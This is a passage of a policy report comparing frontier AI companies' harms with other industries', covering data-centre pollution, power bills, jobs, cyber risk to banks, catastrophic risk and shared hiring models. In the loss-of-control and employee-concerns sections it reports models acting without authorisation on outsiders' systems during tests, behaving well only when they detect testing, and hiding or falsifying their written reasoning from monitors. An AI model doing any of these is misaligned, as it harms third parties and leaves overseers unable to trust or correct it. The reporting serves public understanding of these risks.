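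Han and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of the health costs in a paper first circulated as *The Unpaid Toll*. They excluded climate damage but included data centres' backup diesel generators. They estimated the cost in 2023 at $6.7 billion, including the cost of 433 early deaths. That was about 1.3% of the health cost of all the fuel burned that year in American power stations, factories and buildings. For 2028, they project a cost of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion and about 700 to 1,260 deaths.

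Their figure works out at about $38 of health damage per megawatt-hour, roughly twice Muller's. They counted asthma and other illnesses as well as deaths, and their model uses emissions projected under the rules in force in 2018, whereas Muller used power stations' actual emissions of the main gases for 2025. The difference has little effect on the comparison, because doubling Muller's figure for local air pollution would still leave the ratio below 2%.

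### Gas turbines in Southaven

National averages are a poor measure of the effects on people who live near the worst sites. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some developers install their own gas turbines. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre, near Memphis, runs on turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026 their combined capacity had reached about 1.8 gigawatts, more than that of the largest American nuclear reactor.

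Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, a lung irritant, around the turbines. Levels between April and July 2026 were about 50% higher than in the two previous years, the most unusual rise at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it extended downwind of them. Two nearby power plants could not explain it, since they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did.

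They estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, a loss they value at $49 million. Using a newer study of how fine particles affect adults raises the estimate to 8.5 deaths. Neither figure includes childhood asthma or the particles the turbines emit directly.

Mississippi let the turbines run as temporary equipment, without the emission limits in a power plant's permit. More than 80% of the deaths occur in other states. About 116,000 people live in the area where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Of these residents, 76% are Black and two-thirds live across the state line in Tennessee. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor is 25 kilometres away.

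Selective catalytic reduction, an existing technology that strips nitrogen oxides out of turbine exhaust, would prevent most of this damage. Turbines without it produced about 98% of the fleet's emissions. Over 30 years on a new turbine, it prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost. But over a year or two at one site it costs more than it saves, and a state that counts only its own residents' health will also find it not worth the cost. Qiang and colleagues therefore want emission standards that follow a turbine from site to site.

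Southaven is a real version of the factory and laundry example, and the clearest measured case of a frontier AI company's operations harming outsiders without compensating them. It supports a duty to clean turbine exhaust, but that duty would apply equally to a turbine that powers a steel mill. The number of people affected could grow quickly, because the gas-fired capacity that American developers plan to supply directly to data centres nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts.

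### Electricity bills

Data centres will affect most households through their electricity bills, but researchers disagree about whether data centres raise or lower those bills. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that they lowered average American rates between 2015 and 2024. Residential prices fell by about 0.4% for every 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity. A grid has large fixed costs, and a big new customer can help to pay for them if the grid has power to spare. The paper warns that a shortage of supply could reverse the effect.

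By contrast, estimates that include 2025 find that data centres raised electricity prices. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania found that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40 at the utilities they studied. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay $17 more a year. *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a larger increase, which would be about $38 a year for the same household at July 2026 prices. In *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*, Tuvel (2026) answers "mostly not yet".

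Future increases look larger. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled 371 announced data-centre projects in Texas. In one representative case, serving them all would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $164 a year for the same household. About $112 of that would come from higher wholesale prices and $52 from charges for power lines.

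The $112 is a price effect, since it becomes income for power station owners, while some of the $52 may be a shifted cost. New gas plants near the data centres would cut the total increase to 0.92 cents but would increase local pollution.

Households in the eastern United States are already committed to paying for power capacity for data centres that have not been built. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year, and customers cover the cost. According to BTW Media, PJM's independent monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges in the last four main auctions to data centres. Data centres accounted for $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction, and Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of that was for unbuilt data centres. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for unneeded capacity.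 A study reported in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) found that poorer rural households carry a disproportionate share of such costs.

Rules like Ohio's on reserved capacity address the problem directly. They can be justified without showing that AI companies are unusually harmful, because an aluminium smelter that reserved power and never opened would impose the same costs on its neighbours.

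### Water

Water use is harder to compare because the 2002 pollution accounts covered only air, and nobody has a matching dollar figure for water use in other industries. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, mostly for cooling. American public water systems take in more than twice that amount each day.

Where and when a data centre uses water matters more than the national total. A gallon that evaporates beside a large river has little effect on the neighbours, but the same gallon on the hottest afternoon in a dry town may force the utility to build a bigger pipe. Faivre and Cen cite accounts from communities where data centres changed the water pressure enough to interrupt supplies, and note that local taxpayers often finance the upgrades. As with power lines, the external cost is the part of the bill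 that the data centre does not pay.

### A model of excessive layoffs

Lost jobs could in principle harm people far more than pollution or electricity bills. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing companies will automate more jobs than is good even for their own owners. An employer that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less to spend, which reduces sales for every firm in the market, so the employer's rivals bear most of the loss.

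In a hypothetical market, ten identical firms each employ 1,000 workers at $100,000 a year. AI can do any of the jobs for $30,000 a year, which saves $70,000. A worker who is laid off replaces 30% of the lost pay through new work or benefits, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products. Each layoff therefore reduces the ten firms' combined sales by $35,000 a year. The firms share the market equally, so the firm that made the layoff loses $3,500 in sales and its nine rivals lose $31,500 between them.

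Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose the easiest job costs almost nothing to automate, and the yearly cost of automating the next one rises by $1,000 with each 1% of the workforce that the firm replaces. A firm acting alone would replace 66.5% of its staff, stopping when the next job would cost $66,500 to automate, which is the $70,000 saving minus the firm's own $3,500 in lost sales. If the ten firms could decide together, they would count the full $35,000 in lost sales across all of them and stop at 35%.

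They would also be richer. At 35%, each firm earns about $6.1 million a year more than it would with no automation, while at 66.5% it earns only about $1.2 million more. But no firm gains by holding back alone, since its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales whatever it does. (The ratios of AI costs, replaced income and spending are the paper's own illustration, and the other numbers are invented.)

A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss of sales, so competition makes the problem worse in this model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the gap remains when wages adjust and when new firms enter, but disappears if workers who lose their jobs soon find others that pay as well. They propose a tax on automated jobs.

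The model is coherent but a weak basis for duties on AI developers. In its basic version, firms produce the same amount after automating as before, so the lost spending shows up entirely as lower prices. Lower prices hurt the firms but help everyone who is still buying. The paper adds up profits and wages and omits the buyers' gain. The model also concerns employers' decisions. OpenAI may sell the software, but a bank or retailer decides whom to lay off, so a measure that closed the gap would have to apply to employers in every industry.

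### What has happened to jobs so far

The evidence that AI has harmed employment is much stronger for particular groups of workers than for the workforce as a whole. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs.

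One explanation is that AI can do the routine tasks that employers used to give to beginners. Higher interest rates and the end of a technology hiring boom also affected some of the same occupations at the same time. The study compares workers within the same firm to account for this, but it cannot rule out every other cause.

Call centres have also begun to shrink. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that worldwide call-centre employment, after more than a decade of growth, was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Salesforce has replaced 4,000 support agents with AI, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Yet the Philippine industry, one of the largest, says it added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

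Companies may overstate AI's role in layoffs. Technology firms cut more than 100,000 jobs in 2025 and named AI as a main reason in over half the cases, but an executive who hired too many people has a motive to blame AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records and found no significant effect on pay or hours. However, its data end in 2024, before companies had agents that could finish a day's work unaided.

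Even large losses to workers would not settle whether AI companies owe special duties. Many economists regard displacement as a price effect, because the firm and its customers gain what the worker loses. The usual remedy is social insurance, funded by general taxation, which provides unemployment pay, retraining and help with moving. It covers a call-centre worker whether a chatbot took over the job or the job moved abroad.

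Trade with China is a useful precedent. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2 million and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. Many towns that lost factories took years to recover, and there was little public help. Most of the criticism was that the government had done too little for the workers, and few people concluded that the shops selling Chinese furniture should have had special legal duties.

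This reply assumes that displaced workers can find other work reasonably soon. Long unemployment damages their health and skills, and nobody else gains what they lose. If AI displaced people much faster than earlier technologies did, the public cost would be large, and it would be fair to ask the companies that profited to contribute more. But that would still be an argument about who pays for the insurance, and it would not show that a developer had been careless or should have asked permission before releasing a model.

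### Benefits to outsiders

A comparison that counted only harms would be unfair to any industry, especially one that produces new technology. The economist William Nordhaus, who co-wrote the 2002 pollution accounts, estimated in 2004 that innovating companies in the American economy kept, as extra profit, about 2% of the benefit from their new products and methods between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices.

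The 2% figure is an average over half a century of very different inventions, and AI companies may keep more or less than that. The figure also applies to any innovative industry, including the drug industry, which has had heavy duties for decades.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the benefit of generative AI to its users by asking Americans how much money they would want in return for giving it up for a month. The average answer was $98. With about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024. Economists call this consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. People's answers to such questions are rough, but the total is about 26 times Muller's estimate of the pollution damage from AI's electricity.

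Consumer surplus goes to users, however, so it is not an external benefit. It matters for whether AI is good for society overall, but much less for what AI companies owe to people who do not use AI. The pollution accounts also leave out the consumer surplus of every other industry, so a comparison that counts it for AI has to count it for coal power too. Coal power's consumer surplus must have been enormous, since few people would give up electricity for a month for $98.

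Benefits to people outside a transaction would be stronger evidence in AI companies' favour. Brian Albrecht, an economist who opposes taxes on computing, suggests two in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). Companies may learn from making and using more chips, which may lower costs across the industry as the knowledge spreads. AI may also be a general-purpose technology like steam or electricity, leading people in other fields to inventions its developers never thought of and cannot charge for. If an activity helps outsiders on balance, the theory that justifies taxing pollution also justifies subsidising that activity.

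Albrecht makes this point tentatively. He notes that most of the learning about chips may stay inside Nvidia, the leading chip designer, and so benefit nobody else. He is also wary of arguments from externalities in general, because people can assert whatever benefit or disaster suits their case. His caution seems right, because the spillovers are plausible but nobody has measured them well enough to subtract them from the harm.

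By Muller's rough estimates, if AI raised American output by 0.5%, the damage from its electricity would equal about 2.4% of the gain, or about 12% if output rose by only 0.1%. Even a small amount of growth would therefore outweigh the pollution, but the people who benefit from that growth are often not the people who breathe the exhaust in Southaven.

### Do AI companies do more measured harm?

Pollution from AI companies does much less harm than pollution from the dirtiest ordinary industries, both in total and per dollar of value added. Researchers attribute hundreds of deaths a year to all American data centres, which is a serious harm. But a study cited by Han and colleagues attributes 460,000 American deaths between 1999 and 2020, or about 21,000 a year, to fine particles from coal-fired power stations.

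Growth is unlikely to reverse the ranking soon. The data centres that companies were planning in late 2025 would add about $21 billion a year to the damage. If all of them opened and the industry's value added did not grow, the ratio of damage to value added would reach about 8%, including climate damage. Trucking's ratio was 10% in 2002, even excluding climate damage. The projection for AI would be too low if many data centres switched from the grid to gas turbines without pollution controls.

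Job losses are the harm from AI most likely to exceed that of other industries, but the losses measured so far are small compared with those from Chinese imports, and legal duties on developers would do little for the people affected. AI's routine harms therefore don't support the claim that frontier companies harm outsiders more than ordinary firms do. They do justify requiring cleaner turbines and fairer charges for power lines and water pipes, but lawmakers can apply both requirements to any large user without having to define a frontier AI company.

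## How do the security risks AI companies create compare with those of other hazardous industries?

The claim that AI companies are unusually harmful is stronger for security than for pollution or jobs, because one model can give many people a dangerous skill at once, and because the worst losses experts fear from AI are larger than those from any other industry. But security risks are also the hardest to measure. Economists can count tons of pollution but not disasters that have not happened, and the victim of a cyberattack often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI.

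### Why faster attacks could overwhelm banks

Large computer programs contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. Mistakes that let intruders in are called vulnerabilities, and a tool that takes advantage of one is called an exploit. Until recently, finding a serious vulnerability took a skilled specialist a long time. The finder would usually tell the software's maker privately and give it time, often 90 days, to write a correction, or patch. Attackers then needed days or weeks to build a working exploit. Banks relied on these delays to test each patch before installing it, because a faulty patch can stop payments just as an attack can.

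Frontier models could remove the delays, according to *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), a formal warning adopted on 25 June by the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's watchdog for the whole financial system. The models find more vulnerabilities than people did and can produce an exploit in minutes or hours. The Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) explains that patches can also help attackers, who can use a model to find the mistake a new patch corrects and then break into any bank that has not yet installed the patch.

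Suppose a bank's engineers can test and install ten urgent patches a week. They can easily handle four a week, but if forty arrive each week, the backlog reaches 120 after four weeks and would take another twelve weeks to clear even if no more came. The bank can either test the patches and leave known holes open for months, or install them untested and risk breaking its own systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the European board cites estimates that it cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

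The warning identifies four areas of weakness:

- Time: banks may have to patch complex systems faster than they can do so safely.
- Defenders' skills: many institutions lack the people and tools to test their own systems and detect attacks made with AI.
- Concentration: banks depend on a few AI companies, which in turn depend on cloud providers and widely shared software.
- Authorities' skills: supervisors have to update their stress tests and emergency plans as the models improve.

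Banks can use the same models to defend themselves, and the European board expects defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. But it thinks those gains will arrive gradually over the next few years, while attackers benefit almost at once. Criminals can try an exploit as soon as it works, whereas banks have to wait for their suppliers, follow testing rules, and keep running old systems that weren't designed with security in mind. The board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models*, a note from the law firm CMS.

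The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a similar warning at the end of August. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, its chair, Andrew Bailey, said cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier AI. He asked financial firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems from nothing, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. He also called on governments to support the safe release of advanced models, which many countries have no rules for.

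Bailey's request supports duties on AI companies as well as on banks. The European board also wants EU institutions to get timely access to the newest models so that they can defend themselves, and this may conflict with rules that restrict dangerous models, since a rule meant to keep criminals from using a model could also block EU banks.

### How much damage have attackers done with AI?

There is good evidence that models can carry out cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker can capture in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the test on average, and by the following spring the newest could finish all of it on the same budget. Britain's finance ministry, central bank and financial regulator said in May that frontier models were already better at cyber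 tasks than a skilled practitioner, and worked faster and at lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The evidence of damage is much weaker. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AI companies' own security analyses that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks. But at the end of August, The Record reported that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches and that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. The European board acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited. A simulated network is also probably an easier target than a bank whose staff are watching for intruders.

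A year in which banks patch quickly and few attacks succeed would not show how large the danger had been. Supporters of the warning would say that it worked, and critics would say that the danger was never as large as claimed.

### Biological weapons and loss of control

Bengio and colleagues wrote their assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries. They report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. The tests did not establish that the models would do so, and someone with good instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that these barriers leave substantial uncertainty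 about how much AI adds to the real risk.

Experts have since become more worried. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) cites a recent warning from an international group of experts that frontier models are reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. It also concludes that the likelihood of catastrophic risks from AI remains uncertain.

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. No known case has come close to a catastrophe, but small failures have already affected outsiders. The Record reports that advanced models carried out unauthorised activity against other organisations' systems during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute. Any cost to those organisations was an externality. Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues point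 out that models now detect more often that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and still be dangerous.

### What employees believe about unreleased models

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

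Mills's sources are partly concerned about monitoring. Developers often ask a model to write out its reasoning before it acts, then check it for signs of rule-breaking. The sources say the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

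OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed a recent model's training in order to improve security.

Anonymous accounts like these are weak evidence about the size of the risk, because the two companies employ thousands of people and the most worried are the most likely to talk to a reporter. They are better evidence that developers know important things about their models that officials and customers cannot check, which is one of the traditional reasons for special duties. The accounts also point to a gap in any law that applies only when a company releases a model. A company could avoid the duty by keeping its most dangerous system for internal use, even though the system might still escape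 its controls or be stolen.

### Comparison with nuclear, chemical and oil accidents

| Activity | Worst loss so far | Plausible worst case | Knowledge of the probability | Who can stop the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Chernobyl, 1986: about 30 early deaths and perhaps thousands of later cancer deaths. Fukushima, 2011: more than $90 billion | A large release near a major city, which people could not return to for years | Fair: three major accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years | The operator and emergency services, over days or months |
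| Chemical plants | Bhopal, 1984: thousands of deaths | Tens of thousands of deaths in a crowded city | Good for common accidents, poor for the largest | The operator, often within hours |
| Offshore oil | Deepwater Horizon, 2010: 11 deaths and about $65 billion in costs to BP | A longer spill in a remote sea | Fair: long records of wells and spills | The well's operator, which took 87 days in 2010 |
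| Cyberattacks using AI | No confirmed loss on this scale. Without AI, NotPetya, 2017: about $10 billion | Payments fail in many countries, and banks take years to restore their records | Poor: strong tests of ability, few data on damage | Thousands of banks and software makers, each for its own systems |
| Biological misuse of AI | None known | A pandemic worse than Covid-19, which killed more than 7 million people | Very poor | Health authorities |
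| Loss of control of AI | Unauthorised activity on outsiders' systems | Human extinction, according to some experts | Very poor: expert estimates differ enormously | The developer at first, and later perhaps nobody |

Insurers and regulators can use an industry's accident record to make a first estimate of its risk. The world's nuclear reactors have had three major accidents in a combined total of about 20,000 years of operation, or roughly one every 6,700 years. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only three accidents and combines old and new designs, but few experts would put the true rate a hundred times higher or lower. Frontier AI has no comparable record. New models also differ so much from older ones that a safe year with one generation is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

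Industrial accidents also happen in a particular place. BP's engineers had only one well to work on, and people could escape the gas at Bhopal if they had enough warning. An exploit isn't confined to one place. An AI company can close a criminal's account, but it cannot take back an exploit the criminal has already copied.

However, harm of that sort existed before frontier AI. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released a destructive program called NotPetya against Ukraine. It spread within hours to companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, partly through a Windows vulnerability that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. Governments did not respond by treating software makers like nuclear operators. If AI mainly makes such attacks more frequent, the case for special duties depends on the size of the increase. Biological misuse and loss of control differ more clearly from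 the harms software has caused before, but the evidence for these risks is weaker.

### Criminals, software makers and defenders

Responsibility for a cyberattack is more divided than responsibility for a burst oil well, which has an obvious owner. If a thief uses AI to attack a bank through a flaw in its software, the thief commits the crime, but a software company created the flaw and the bank may have been slow to patch it. The AI company supplied a tool that made the attack cheaper, though the thief could perhaps have used a rival's tool instead.

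The law usually puts most of the blame on the criminal, but it sometimes gives suppliers duties too. In the EU, businesses that sell certain ingredients for explosives must report suspicious purchases to the police or another national authority. The seller may be the only party able to notice a bomb plan, even though it is not to blame for the bomb. An AI company that runs its own model is in a similar position, because it can look for users who seem to be preparing an attack.

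Such a duty would stop working once criminals had an equally capable model on their own computers. The European Systemic Risk Board expects them to get one eventually, through a leak, theft, open release or their own development. If downloadable models stay six or seven months behind the best closed ones, restricting a new model gives defenders about half a year to find and fix the software flaws it could exploit. The delay will do little good if banks spend it waiting for software makers to release patches.

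In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their strongest cyber models from general release and offered them to selected technology firms, banks and governments to look for flaws in important software. Each repair to a widely used program protects everyone who relies on it, including people who have never paid for AI, so these access programmes create an external benefit. Early access went mainly to American institutions, and by July Anthropic had suspended its programme, citing US export controls.

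A fair estimate of the companies' effect on security would subtract the attacks their models prevent from the attacks they make possible, but nobody has good figures for either. The European board's judgement that attackers are ahead for now seems reasonable, because it rests on the familiar fact that banks change their systems slowly. However, it applies to a transition that may last only a few years.

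### Why sceptics think the risks are overstated

Results on the simulated network improved from a third of the test to all of it within months. Sceptics can fairly point out that no wave of AI-driven bank failures has followed the warnings, and that a regulator has much less to lose from a false alarm than from silence before a crisis. But neither point accounts for the improvement in the test results.

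Skeptics have a stronger case when they question estimates of extinction risk. Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers and found a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Skill at building AI does not make someone good at predicting extinction, and an estimate that doubles when the wording changes should not be treated as a measurement. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that economists who study these risks usually assume that an AI far more capable than people, with different goals, would harm them, and seldom ask what incentives it would have to help or harm. This is a good reason to lower an estimate, but an estimate of zero would need much stronger evidence.

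### The value of avoiding a small chance of catastrophe

Economists can put a price on a risk of death without knowing who will die. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. US federal agencies use a similar value when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade or two. Removing that risk would be worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

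The result depends heavily on the 1% probability. The table repeats the calculation with a probability of 0.01%, for 340 million Americans and an economy of $31 trillion a year.

| | 1% chance | 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Value of removing the risk, per person | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Value to all Americans | $34 trillion | $340 billion |
| Spread over ten years | $3.4 trillion a year | $34 billion a year |
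| Share of US output | 11% | 0.1% |
| Value of removing a tenth of the risk | $340 billion a year | $3.4 billion a year |

If a strict licensing system for frontier models cost $10 billion a year and removed a tenth of the risk, its benefits would be 34 times its cost at the higher probability but only about a third of its cost at the lower one. In the second case, the country would be better off without it. We cannot tell from any accident record which probability is closer to the truth.

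Jones's full model also allows for the possibility that safety spending does not work well. Jones's main estimate is that the United States should spend 15.8% of its output on safety each year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was about 8%, but in a third of them the best amount was zero. It was also zero when Jones reduced the risk from 1% to 0.1% and kept the other main assumptions the same. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

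The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the simpler calculation. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, and in the model it reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model appears to count only one year's cost for ten years of spending, so its percentages are probably too high.

Other economists get large figures even from small risks. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, even if the risk is at the bottom of the range that AI experts suggest. Their calculation assumes that the spending would remove the danger completely, whereas Jones's figure of zero comes from asking whether the spending would reduce the danger enough to be worthwhile.

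The value of the loss is disputed as well as its probability. The American judge Richard Posner, writing about the remote chance that a physics experiment could destroy the planet, valued each life at $50,000, because people do not seem to pay for safety in strict proportion to tiny risks. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) argues that a life is worth the same however small the threat to it, and uses $5 million instead. With six billion people on Earth, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everyone is then an expected loss of $30 million rather than $300,000. The choice between two defensible methods can therefore change the answer by another factor of 100.

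These calculations do not depend on counting people who are not yet born. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. The public also cannot assume that the companies will do enough on their own. Jones compares their race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory sees little point in slowing down alone because it expects its rivals to continue regardless.

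The cost of a duty therefore matters as much as the size of the possible disaster. A requirement to test models and report serious incidents might cost $200 million a year. If it removed a hundredth of the risk, it would be worth $340 million a year even at the lower probability. A halt to frontier training could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year in lost benefits, so its supporters would need evidence that the chance of catastrophe is much closer to 1% than to 0.01%.

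## How do AI companies affect people's rights, and can that be measured?

AI can cause harms other than pollution and disasters. For example, a voter may miss an election because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline, or every employer in town may reject a good applicant for the same mistaken reason. These losses are important but have no market price, so economists' methods are of limited use here. Human rights law provides a way to rank such harms, and governments have already endorsed a version of it for business.

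### How the UN judges severity

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), every company should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with any harm it is involved in. It should look for possible harm, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked and explain what it did. Lawyers call this process human rights due diligence.

The principles judge the severity of a harm by how grave it is for each person (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and whether anyone can put the victims back roughly where they were. A customer can change a leaked password, but nobody can make a leaked medical diagnosis secret again. A company that cannot tackle every problem at once should start with the most severe.

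The principles apply to all companies, whatever their size or industry, but the effort they require varies. A small firm can usually manage with simple procedures, while a company whose work could do severe harm should report formally on how it deals with the danger, even if it has few staff. This supports heavier duties for frontier AI companies as a matter of degree, since a mistake in a product with a billion users can affect many people. But the same reasoning applies to a mining company or a clothing retailer, so it doesn't support a separate legal category for AI. The principles also create no new obligations in international law.

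Unlike cost-benefit analysis, the United Nations text does not let a company's good works offset a failure to respect rights. For example, the hours ChatGPT saves its users would not excuse a breach of someone else's privacy.

### When many employers use one model

If a hundred firms use the same screening model, an applicant it wrongly rejects at one firm is likely to be wrongly rejected at the others. Researchers call this reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming of a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers who all adopt the same algorithm can end up with worse staff overall, even if it is more accurate than what each used before. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked whether monoculture also leads to the same people being rejected everywhere, and suggested that models built from shared parts could have this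 effect too.

Imagine 1,000 qualified people who each apply to the same ten employers, and suppose each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them.

| | Ten independent decisions | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with no wrongful rejection | About 349 | 900 |
| People all ten employers wrongly reject | Almost certainly none | 100 |

If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, the chance that all ten wrongly reject a particular person is one in ten billion when they decide independently, but one in ten when they share a model. An auditor who checked any single employer would find the same 10% error rate in both cases, so testing one customer at a time cannot detect that the same people are being rejected everywhere.

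Most real cases lie between these extremes, because employers may use different models that make some of the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for two decision-makers. If both have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, they make the same error in a share p² + ρp(1 − p) of cases. With a 10% error rate, that share is 1% if the errors are independent and 10% if they are identical.

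The paper then measured the correlation for 15 open-weight models that had to tell true statements from false ones. One method of reading the models' internal states gave a correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. At these correlations, two employers would both wrongly reject about 42 of the 1,000 applicants if their models came from the same family and 33 if they came from different families, compared with 10 if the models' errors were independent. An employer that bought its model from a different supplier would therefore remove only about a fifth of the overlap. These numbers only illustrate the size of the effect, because judging facts is not the same task as judging applicants.

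### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Other tests find that models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

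Part of this overlap may come from the questions, since human exam candidates also fall for the same attractive wrong answers. A second opinion still has some value. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, although a user would not know which one to believe. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that the question format also matters. There were hardly any multiple-choice questions that all 67 models got wrong. There were some in open-ended mathematics and programming, and more than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest.

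The best evidence from real decisions concerns pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 4% for all ten. If the ten decisions had been independent, each with the company's average rejection rate of about 42%, only about one person in 6,000 would have been recommended for rejection every time.

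The study did not test whether the games predict good work, so some of the 4% may have been poor candidates for all ten jobs. But when the researchers ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, each one was recommended by at least one model. The study is good evidence that one vendor's software can repeatedly reject the same people, but weaker evidence about frontier AI companies, since pymetrics was a specialist that trained a small model for each client.

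### Does a shared model exclude more people?

Raghavan, who helped start this debate, has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten won't get one, whether or not the employers share a model. A shared model changes which ten people miss out, and the runner-up at one firm may be the next firm's first choice because the top candidate has already been hired.

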